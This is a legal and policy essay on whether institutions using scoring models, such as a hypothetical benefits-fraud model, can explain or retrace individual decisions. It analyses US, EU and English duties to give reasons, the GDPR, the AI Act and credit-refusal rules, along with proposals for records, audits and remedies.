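McConvey and colleagues tried six methods for making the results fairer between groups. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience persist or get worse.

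The researchers' claim that a college under such a contract could not detect or correct the misdirected methods seems doubtful. They found the problem by comparing risk scores with students' group and eventual results, and a college has all three. The study covers one college and simulates the contract, but it suggests that outputs are enough to check how errors fall on different groups. They are not enough to explain an individual case. If a struggling student asks why no advisor contacted him, the college can show him his low risk score but not how the model produced it.

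### The case for secrecy

A provider that has spent years building a model would lose part of its investment if a rival could read the parameters in a court file, and fewer companies might then build such models. Disclosure could also let claimants game the model. Some might put off registering a recent move if they learned that it raises their score. Cofone and Strandburg take both risks seriously. Gaming wastes people's effort and makes a model less informative, so the decision-maker must screen more or make worse decisions.

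They define gaming, however, as only behaviour that society has reason to discourage, so a claimant who avoids an unjustified flag isn't gaming the model. If the office told her about the zero and she got her employer to file June's wages, the model would have better data. Other inputs, such as her age, are hard to manipulate.

They distrust secrecy claims because they treat institutions and providers as agents of the public, in the economist's sense of people who act on someone else's behalf and may put their own interests first. An office that paid for a poor model and the company that sold it both have reasons to keep it secret that are unrelated to preventing fraud, so neither should judge whether secrecy is necessary.

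Cofone and Strandburg would begin by disclosing how often the model is wrong, in which direction and for which groups, since this information doesn't help fraudsters or competitors. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the institution could rebut by explaining them. An imbalance like the one between women and men in Amsterdam's pilot should trigger that presumption. To measure its errors properly, the office would have to investigate some people at random. The proposal also does less for the claimant than for the public, because a model with a very low error rate can still have misread a wage field in the claimant's own case.

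### Inspection by an expert, and terms in the contract

A court can often protect a trade secret and still get an answer about the model. It can appoint an expert, bind the expert to confidentiality, and ask for the result of a test instead of the model itself. In Loomis's case, an expert could have changed the number of arrests and reported whether the scores changed, without revealing the model's weights. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a related approach to credit scoring. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. An expert still needs access to everything the test requires, as the failed attempt to reproduce Houston's scores shows. Few people will go to court over a request for bank statements, so inspection by an expert can't be the claimant's only remedy.

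The office could spare her the lawsuit by asking for the right terms before it buys the model:

- The provider keeps every version that has scored a claimant, or deposits a copy with a third party, until the time for complaints has passed.
- The office can run a complainant's original and corrected records through that version at no extra charge.
- The office receives the data preparation code and learns of any update in advance.
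- Courts, regulators and their experts may inspect the code and parameters in confidence.
- The office may tell a claimant which facts determined her result.

The right to run corrected records would have made the most difference in Houston, where the district had to pay for a complete new analysis to fix one teacher's score. Such tests also reveal little of what the provider keeps secret. Someone who could send unlimited queries might train a copy of the model on the answers, but the provider can limit the tests to people who have complained and log each test.

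A single city may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large company. It could buy jointly with other cities, or score claimants with a small model of its own, as Amsterdam tried to do. If the city signs without these terms, it can truthfully tell the claimant that the provider won't let it answer her question, but it agreed to that arrangement without her consent.

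## What the law asks an institution to show

A claimant who gets that answer can complain to a court, a data protection authority or another body that can require a better one. Depending on the legal duty, the office must then replay the decision, identify the factors that determined it, explain the score or justify the referral. Traditional duties to give reasons mostly require a justification. Newer rules on automated decisions, and an older American rule on credit, come closer to requiring the office to identify the determining factors. Because the office is hypothetical, this section can apply each legal system to it in turn.

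### Holding an agency to its first reasons

US courts judge a federal agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions in one dispute, both called *SEC v. Chenery*. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to treat those shares like everyone else's, saying that principles of fairness in earlier court rulings required the refusal. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's experience with reorganisations supported the refusal, but the SEC had not relied on that experience in its order, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC made the same decision again, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

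The managers ended up in the same position as before. The rule requires an agency to commit to a reason when it decides, but it does not protect people from an unwelcome result.

The same rule settled an immigration dispute. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security announced DACA, a programme that let many people who had come to the country illegally as children apply to stay temporarily. In 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended it because she considered it unlawful. After a lower court asked for a better explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum that added policy reasons.

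The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasoning more fully or take new action for new reasons. Nielsen had not taken new action, and her reasoning had little to do with Duke's. The Court dismissed most of it as "post hoc rationalization", judged the department on Duke's reasons, and ruled against it.

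Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the rule excludes only "after-the-fact explanations advanced by agency lawyers during litigation" and not official explanations from the agency's own decision-makers (quoted in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law). Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defends the majority's refusal to consider the later reasons, though he was not neutral, having co-written a brief against the department.

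This disagreement matters for models because the institution itself usually explains the score. Under Kavanaugh's view, a court might accept reasons that LIME produced months after a decision, as long as the responsible official adopted them, whereas the majority would require those reasons to match the agency's reasoning at the time.

*Chenery* binds only federal agencies, and US courts seldom review the mere decision to investigate someone. So suppose for now that a federal agency pays the claimant's benefits and stopped them because she scored 0.74.

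### Late reasons and late explanations

A forbidden post hoc rationalisation and a post-hoc explanation of a model have similar names, and both can let an agency choose convenient reasons after someone challenges its decision. Lawyers who write an agency's reasons after someone has sued know which reasons they need. An agency that tries three explanation methods after a complaint can likewise send the claimant the most convenient result. In both cases, the claimant has already had to respond to the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

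An explanation of a model is better judged by whether it is faithful to the model than by when it was produced. If an agency has archived the model version that scored a person, it can compute months later which facts were enough to settle the outcome, and the answer will be as accurate as it would have been on the day of the decision. This resembles the fuller account of the original reasoning that the Supreme Court allows. An explanation taken from a small decision tree that imitates the model is more like Nielsen's memorandum, because it may have little to do with how the model reached its output.

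The analogy also fails because *Chenery* concerns the grounds an agency gave, and a model's output comes with none. Suppose the agency's original letter said only that the claimant's score was above the threshold. The agency could defend that ground in court without any post hoc rationalisation. It would still have to persuade the court that stopping benefits on the basis of such a score was reasonable. For that it would need evidence that the model is accurate and a legal basis for using it, but it might never have to find out that the zero in her wage field made the difference.

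US courts are also reluctant to examine what an official was actually thinking. They usually accept the stated reason unless there is strong evidence of bad faith, though in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. This reluctance makes sense for officials, since questioning them is intrusive and their memories are unreliable, but much less sense for an archived model, because an expert can test the stated reason by rerunning it.

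### Reasons in the EU and in England

The EU's treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that the reasons must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The institution should normally give them with the decision. National authorities have a similar duty when they apply EU law. A city benefits office mostly applies national law, so the claimant's right to reasons would usually depend on her own country's rules.

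The Court of Justice treats whether an institution gave reasons as a separate question from whether those reasons were right. An institution that writes "you moved recently and your income is irregular" could pass the first test even if neither fact affected the score. The claimant could still challenge the decision by showing that the reasons were false or inadequate, but to show that they were false, she would need access to the model or a court willing to have someone test it for her.

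English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in *Doody* in 1993 but ruled that fairness required the Home Secretary to give reasons to certain prisoners serving life sentences. Statutes require reasons for many decisions, including many about benefits. A claimant whose name goes to fraud investigators would probably have no right to reasons until the benefits office made a decision about her payments.

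Where an institution has a duty to give reasons, English courts also restrict the reasons it can add later. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council refused to house a man who had left Greece with his family, saying that it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them there. During the court case, the council's officer gave a different reason, which was that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal held that a council may clarify its reasons in court but should not normally replace them, and it overturned the refusal.

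The court rejected the officer's second reason even though it may well have been the real one. Such rules hold an institution to what it told the person, rather than testing whether that explanation was faithful. Suppose the benefits office wrote to the claimant that it had stopped her payments because she had recently moved, then learned during the court case that a missed appointment had made the difference. Under *Ermakov*, this discovery would probably come too late to save the decision, even though it was accurate. An office that expects to defend its decisions in an English court therefore has good reason to analyse them before it writes to claimants.

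### The ten-euro phone contract

A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

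Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that anything it had not already told CK was a trade secret. It had told her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The ruling became final. The firm had told CK nothing new since, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to work out what the firm should hand over.

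The court's expert thought that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the firm had used
- the formula behind the score
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

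The court had noticed that CK was told her credit standing was very good, even though the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. It suspected that the firm's account was untrue. It asked the EU's Court of Justice what "meaningful information" includes, and whether CK must be able to check that the account is accurate.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her understand which of her data the firm used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. She must be able to understand the explanation because its purpose is to let her express her view and contest the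 decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR entitles her to do.

The ruling therefore excludes two easy answers from the benefits office. The office can't just provide a log of all the calculations, which would be accurate but unreadable. It also can't give her a readable account taken from an imitation of the model, because that would describe principles that nobody had applied to her. The CJEU added that complex processing does not relieve an institution of its duty to explain, so an office can't escape the duty by choosing a model it doesn't understand. France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar position on public bodies in 2018.

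However, complying may be easier than this suggests. The Court said that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the benefits office could produce one by running its model a few times. It could tell the claimant that she would have scored 0.44 with June's wages on file and 0.64 without the missed appointment, and that either score would have kept her off the list. It wouldn't have to do the much harder search for the smallest set of facts that was enough to refer her.

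This approach works badly when either of two facts is enough to produce the result, because changing only one of them leaves the result the same. An office that takes the words "actually applied" seriously should therefore also test changing several facts at once when no single change reverses the result.

The Court considered two possible reasons for the contradictory scores. If Dun & Bradstreet had never sent CK the profile that the phone company used, she could demand it under her right of access to her data. If the real profile differed from the result the firm had given her, the firm would have to explain the difference, including how it had obtained the real profile. It could not satisfy this duty by explaining a second calculation that had played no part in the refusal.

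The firm had claimed secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a general exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case. An institution that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The list of scores the expert wanted would have to go through this process if it identified other people.

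The Vienna court had warned that the right would be worthless if companies could give false explanations that nobody could check. The CJEU did not give CK a general right to verify the explanation herself. It pointed out that she can check whether her personal data are correct, but a company can use correct data and still misdescribe how it used them. The requirement that an explanation match the procedure "actually applied" will therefore mean little unless regulators and courts test explanations against the model.

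### Decisions without a human

CK's right to an explanation is strongest for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

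The benefits office would object that its officials make the final decision on every claim. A 2023 CJEU ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to banks, weakened this argument. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The office draws strongly on its model's score, since it sends everyone above 0.70 to the investigators. It is still unclear whether an investigation affects the claimant significantly enough for the rule on automated decisions to apply. A letter asking for bank statements might not, but home visits and suspended payments are much more likely to.

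The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving humans out of decisions about drivers' accounts, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Uber's software suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it closed some permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. A French human rights group submitted complaints from 171 drivers, and the case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) had reported the fine in August.

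The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions unlawfully between 2018 and 2022 and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped both practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. On the authority's reasoning, Uber would have broken the law even if it could have traced every suspension to the exact rating that triggered it. Article 22 mainly concerns whether an institution may fully automate a decision and what the person affected can do about it, though an institution that can't retrace a decision will struggle to answer a challenge.

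In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Britain has already replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows automated decisions in more circumstances but still requires institutions to tell people about such decisions and let people contest them.

### The AI Act's explanations and logs

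Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help the claimant even if an official made the final decision. It applies when an institution bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to a recital reproduced on Springlex, an online edition of EU laws, the decision must be based "mainly" on the output. The person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

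Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argued before the Act's adoption that the article would add little if the GDPR already contained one. The Court of Justice has since confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does. Article 86 mainly adds a right for people subject to decisions in which a human took part, and in public administration that may be most people.

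The benefits office could try to comply by telling the claimant only that the model gave a score of 0.74, that this put the claimant on a list, and that an official then reviewed the file. This describes the system's role without naming any fact that affected the score, so the claimant couldn't dispute the missing wages. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The recital supports this reading, since it says that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

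It is also uncertain whether her case qualifies. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and deciding to grant, reduce or reclaim them. A model that only chooses whom to investigate is a borderline case, though the investigation may well lead to reduced benefits.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the European Union's rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

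| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| The AI Act in general, which includes Article 86 | From 2 August 2026 |
| Classification, logging and documentation of high-risk systems in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

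The amending regulation does not postpone Article 86 by name, so the right seems to be in force. But the right applies only if the institution uses a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the claimant can't safely count on Article 86 before then.

She might have to wait even longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when those rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this rule also covers Article 86. A benefits office that installed its model in November 2027 and never redesigned it might owe no explanation under the Act for almost three years. Routine retraining on newer cases might well not count as a significant change, even though it can reverse thousands of decisions.

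From December 2027, the Act will also require records that could help with retracing. High-risk systems must automatically log events while they run, and the provider and the institution must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Before selling a system, the provider must write technical documentation that covers matters such as its design, training data and testing, and must keep this documentation for ten years. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the amendments extend a simplified form of the documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in annual turnover.

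An institution could meet all these duties and still be unable to replay a decision. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor the system, and the Act does not generally require them to contain every input about every person. Documentation describes a model but need not include its parameters. The Act also requires the institution to keep the logs for only six months. The delivery driver whom the office referred on 3 March complained in September, by which time the office could lawfully have deleted the logs unless another law required it to keep them longer.

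Even so, the documentation could be useful to others besides the claimant. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain it through the national regulator when they need it for their work. An equality authority could then check whether the provider had ever compared the model's error rates for women and men.

### Why a lender said no

US credit law requires institutions to disclose the determinants of a decision more directly than any of the rules on public administration do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the same rule applied to a benefits office, the office could not answer the claimant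 by saying only that a score of 0.74 is above the threshold of 0.70.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a car loan, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. The emphasis is almost the opposite of the *Chenery* rule's, because the applicant is entitled to the actual reason whether or not it is a good one.

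The commentary also describes acceptable ways to find the principal reasons, which suit a points table. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, using either all applicants or only those who just passed. The choice of comparison can change the answer, as in this invented case, where an applicant needs 41 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
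|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Time at address | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 30 | 46 | 42 |

Compared with all applicants, she loses 10 points on income and 6 on time at her address. Compared with those who just passed, she loses 4 on income and 8 on time at her address. With only two factors, a lender could mention both. Real points tables have more, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so which factors she hears about may depend on the comparison the lender uses.

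In a points table with independent inputs, the comparison with all applicants gives the same amounts as Shapley values, apart from the sign. Lenders that have moved to boosted trees may therefore see Shapley values as a natural replacement for that comparison. But in a model with interactions, Shapley values may be a poor guide to what would have changed the decision. Conditional attribution is especially risky because it could lead a lender to name a factor it hadn't scored, which the commentary forbids.

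In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, said that a lender can't excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by pointing to the complexity of its model. The Bureau also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may not be possible for some models. A circular is only guidance, and the Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

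Even an accurate notice may be of limited use to the applicant. The commentary allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short or how much longer it should have been, so the applicant may not know what to change. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a European lender would probably have to say more.

### Which answers would be enough

A replay alone does not meet any of these duties, although it may be the only way to check an answer. The Houston teachers' case came closest to making a replay a legal requirement, because the court was troubled that nobody could verify the scores.

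| Duty | What the institution must show | Mainly requires | Is a replay enough? | Is an unfaithful explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies (*Chenery*) | The reasons it gave when it acted, and that they support the decision | Justification | No | Possibly, if it gave the explanation at the time and nobody exposes it |
| EU duty to state reasons | Its reasoning, normally with the decision | Justification | No | It may count as a statement of reasons, but the decision can still fall |
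| English law | Adequate reasons, if a statute or fairness requires them | Justification | No | Possibly, until someone shows that it is false |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | Explanation based on determinants | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | A lawful basis for automating the decision, and safeguards such as a way to contest it | Justification | No | No |
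| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation | No | Probably not |
| AI Act logging and documentation | Records of how the system works and how it has run | Records that may support a replay | No | No |
| US credit refusals | The principal reasons, from factors actually considered or scored | Determinants | No | No |

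## Whether accountability can survive a failure to retrace

Suppose the benefits office can't give the claimant any of these answers. It has archived the model that scored her, and rerunning it returns 0.74. An official has changed her 300 inputs one at a time, and no single change reverses the referral. A search for a smaller set of facts that are enough on their own to produce the referral has run for a week without finishing. The office writes to her that it stands by the referral but can't tell her what produced it.

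Many people would say that the office can't answer for such a decision. Their argument has four steps:

1. To answer for a decision, an institution must give the grounds on which it acted.
2. Where a model's output settles the case, those grounds are the operative determinants, the facts and computations that made the difference.
3. With some models, nobody can recover the operative determinants.
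4. So the institution can't answer for the decisions it makes with those models.

Caputo (2026) makes a similar argument about government in general in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. If nobody can understand an official action or tell who is responsible for it, nobody can properly review, contest or punish it. Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth, and no amount of testing or auditing would then make such a model fit for choosing whom to investigate. But each of those three steps can be challenged, and the conclusion is less convenient for the office than it sounds.

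### Officials misreport their reasons too

Before the office had a model, a caseworker chose whom to investigate. If the claimant had asked him why he picked her, he might have said that her income was irregular. The real cause might have been her tone on the phone, and he might not have known it. If accountability requires institutions to give the true causes of their decisions, few institutions have ever been accountable for their decisions.

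In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) remarks that we don't understand how humans make decisions either. Some officials also misreport deliberately. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners on keeping records for accountability. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the content and timing of records, put events in favourable categories, or falsified records.

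Still, a caseworker's stated reason is useful to a forum even when it is a poor report of what went on in his head, because it is partly a promise about future cases. If he says that he chose the claimant for her irregular income, a lawyer can ask why he passed over others whose income was just as irregular. His answer commits him to treating the next such claimant the same way or explaining the difference, and his manager can discipline him if he turns out to have lied. The score of 0.74 comes with no such promise, because nobody at the office has undertaken to treat irregular hours in any particular way, and the next retraining may change how the model treats them.

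But the office can rerun a model with one fact changed, which it can't do with a caseworker. Caputo suggests that research on the inner workings of AI may eventually let courts verify an agency's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human administrators. Caputo calls this speculative, though some of this verification is already possible for a model with 300 recorded inputs.

The first step is therefore too demanding if "grounds" means a full causal history, but it seems right if the word means reasons that a forum can test and that the institution will have to stand by. A forum tests a caseworker's reasons by questioning him and a model's by rerunning it. An office that can't analyse its model, and where no official judged the case independently, is in a worse position than one that can offer either test.

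### Grounds for trusting the system

Kroll's main argument bears on the second step. Somebody at the office decided that this model was fit to choose whom to investigate. That person had reasons, or should have had, and on Kroll's view the institution must answer for them. Kroll would have institutions set out their assumptions, their choices and their evidence that the system is adequate, instead of explaining each output.

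Kroll's example is a credit model that learns to use the quality of applicants' clothes. Well-dressed applicants may well have higher incomes, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up. Kroll thinks the lender should reject such a model during evaluation, before any applicant needs an explanation. The benefits office could likewise explain why it trained its model on old investigations, what error rate it accepted, and why it set the threshold at 0.70, without tracing a path through any of the model's 500 trees.

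Pamuk reaches a similar position from democratic theory in *Beyond Transparency*. Pamuk wants governments to give "system-level justifications", explaining in terms the public can follow why a system distributes benefits and burdens as it does. One example is a policy the US State Department announced in 2025 of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revoking visas. The department revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, according to news reports. The public could not use a list of the phrases that the tool weighs most heavily to judge whether the government should be doing this at all.

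Pamuk also objects to counterfactual explanations. Parents might learn from a child protection system that they would get their child back if they moved house or had mental health treatment. They couldn't judge whether the advice made sense, but they could hardly refuse it. As a result, the explanation would give them some power over the outcome but also give the state more power over them. The objection is much weaker when the claimant learns from a letter that June's wages are missing, because she only has to correct a record.

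Good reasons to trust a system overall may be of little use to a person it has wronged. Suppose the office tests its model and finds that the rule about empty wage fields leads to a wrongful referral for one claimant in 500. It might reasonably decide to use the model anyway. But that is 60 people out of 30,000, and the office can't resolve any of their complaints by citing the test results.

Workplace drug tests suggest that evidence of a method's general reliability can be enough for someone who can check that the method worked properly in her own case. An employer who dismisses a driver over a failed test defends the decision by citing the test's reliability, and nobody expects the manager to explain the chemistry. But if the laboratory has kept the sample, the driver can have it tested again. The Houston teachers had no equivalent way to check their own results.

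The claimant could make such a check without learning the operative determinants. The office could print out her 300 fields, let her correct the wrong ones, and run the model again. If her score fell below 0.70, she would be off the list, and nobody would need to know which correction had lowered it. But at two minutes a field, this would take her ten hours, and she might pass over the zero in the wage field because nobody had told her what a zero could mean. The check also wouldn't help her if every field was correct and the model had referred her because of the caseworker's remark. She needs to know the determinants to argue that a true fact should not have counted.

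Kroll is right that an institution must answer for choosing its system, but too quick to set aside explanations of individual results. The second step should be that the factors that determined a result are part of the grounds for it, along with the reasons for adopting the model. European data protection law already lends support to this view, since it entitles people to know the principles "actually applied" to their data.

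### Models that the office could have read

An office that says it can't recover the determinants may mean that it has deleted the model version, that its provider won't allow access, or that the computation is too hard. It could have prevented the first with an archive and the second with better contract terms. Only the third comes from the model itself. The proofs that the computation is hard concern the worst case, so the office may still succeed for most claimants.

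The office could also have chosen a different model. Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reconstructed part of COMPAS, is the best-known advocate of using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* accepts trade-offs, but observes that many decision systems already use simpler methods, such as decision trees, and that people may overestimate the problem of opacity even in complex systems.

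The loss of accuracy can be tiny, as it was on the health survey data that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used. It could be larger for benefit fraud, so the office should measure it on its own data and state it as a number of people. If the unreadable model would find 20 more cases of fraud a year, the office has to decide whether finding them justifies making 3,000 referrals that it may be unable to explain.

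Rudin's case is weaker for files full of letters and caseworkers' notes, because a points table can't take text as input. The office could have a language model extract specific facts from the file, such as whether the claimant missed an appointment in May, and feed only those facts to a points table. An official could check them against the file, and the claimant could dispute them. This would discard any other information the language model might have drawn from the file, but the office shouldn't be using some of that information, such as an inference from the claimant's surname.

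A readable model can still be a bad one, as Amsterdam's pilot showed. But the third step is true of fewer decisions than it seems, and when it is true, a choice the institution made usually led to it.

### When the missing answer is the breach

A forum can still hold an office to account for a decision the office can't explain, and it can judge "we don't know" as harshly as any other answer. Similarly, a shopkeeper who can't produce receipts for a tax inspector still owes the tax.

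Kroll likewise thinks that in engineering, when a system does harm and its controllers can't explain it, we should call this "malpractice" instead of declaring the system inscrutable. Kroll compares this to medicine, where the law punishes doctors who fall below the standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome. The court in Houston reasoned similarly when it let the teachers' claim go to trial without proof that any score was wrong.

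The better conclusion is therefore that an office is at fault when it relies on a decision it can't retrace. A court or legislature then has to choose the consequence.

| Consequence | What the claimant gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | The referral no longer stands | The office can refer her again with the same model |
| Fresh human decision | An official considers her file and gives reasons | The official may simply follow the score |
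| Shifted burden of proof | The office must prove its case without the score | Some people who committed fraud will keep the money |
| Ban on use | The model can't refer her or anyone else | Whatever replaces it may be worse |

Annulment works when a court can undo the harm, for instance by restoring stopped payments. It does little for someone after investigators have searched their home. The agency may also make the same decision again with better reasons, as the SEC did against the managers in *Chenery*.

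A fresh decision gives the claimant a person she can question, as long as the official doesn't see the score first. If 300 people a year complained and each review took 20 minutes, the office would need 100 hours of staff time, which it can surely spare.

Shifting the burden of proof seems best when money is at stake. To stop the claimant's payments, the office would have to show that she had hidden income, for example from her bank statements. The party that chose the model would then bear the consequences of not knowing how it works. Shifting the burden wouldn't help her much against the referral itself, because an office needs little or no proof to start an investigation.

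A ban makes sense when the failure is common. One referral in 3,000 that can't be retraced hardly justifies abandoning a model that otherwise works, but an office that can't retrace a third of its referrals should stop using the model until it can. Without the threat of a ban, the office might treat the other three measures as routine. If it refers 3,000 people and only 30 complain, it can annul those 30 referrals and carry on as before with the other 2,970.

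### Records in place of a retrace

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that explanations of a model often reveal too little about the wider decision process for a regulator or court to assess that process. They want institutions to keep records that let an outsider review the whole process, and they call this reviewability. The idea comes from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that begins well before the decision and includes its effects. The institution would decide what to record at each stage, from commissioning the system and choosing training data to making individual decisions and investigating complaints.

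Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions behind it. Institutions may fail to record these things because nobody thinks they matter, which the paper calls "unwitting opacity". The zero in the claimant's wage field is a good example. If the programmer had written down that empty fields become zeros, and why, a reviewer could have seen that the system treats late filing the same as earning nothing. The office could then have fixed the problem for every claimant at once, whereas an explanation of one score might never have led to that fix.

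They also warn against recording and disclosing everything, because a reviewer may not find what matters in a mass of files. An incomplete record may even mislead a reviewer about where the fault lies. Their framework suits a regulator or court better than it suits the claimant, who would still want to know why she was on the list. This emphasis is largely deliberate, since they doubt that ordinary people should have to understand the models used to judge them.

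Brandes focuses more on what the record of a single decision must contain. A reader who has only that record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, derive it again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes uses these requirements to derive ten questions that a record should answer, on matters such as the evidence, the rule and the authority behind the decision.

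Brandes allows an exception when a decision cannot be derived again, provided the record states this and explains why. An office that couldn't retrace its referrals could therefore still keep good records, as long as it admitted the problem in each one. The admission would help the claimant, who would learn at once that she should ask for a fresh decision. But if the admission had no consequences, the office could print it on every letter and continue making referrals it couldn't retrace.

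Brandes also tested how much a computer can check, using 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect. A standard automatic check, which compares a record with a template, rejected every copy that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were all empty. Brandes designed three further checks, but a false record passed all four. If the office recorded that irregular hours had determined the referral when the missing wages had, no check on the record alone would reveal the error, and someone would have to run the model to find it.

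Real records look no better. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and copies of these statements go into a public database. The database's template fully covers four of Brandes's ten questions, partly covers two, and omits four, including how to challenge the decision. Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. Only two addressed any of the four omitted questions in their free text, and 18 did not explain there why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and users may receive more information than the database holds. Even so, a benefits office with a similar template might well give "score above threshold" as its reason 3,000 times a year and pass every automatic check.

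Caputo's proposals are for American agencies, which have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and courts would treat the dossier as part of the record of any decision made with that system. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify which updates amount to amending the rule the system applies and so require a formal process first. Under "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited its system against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise.

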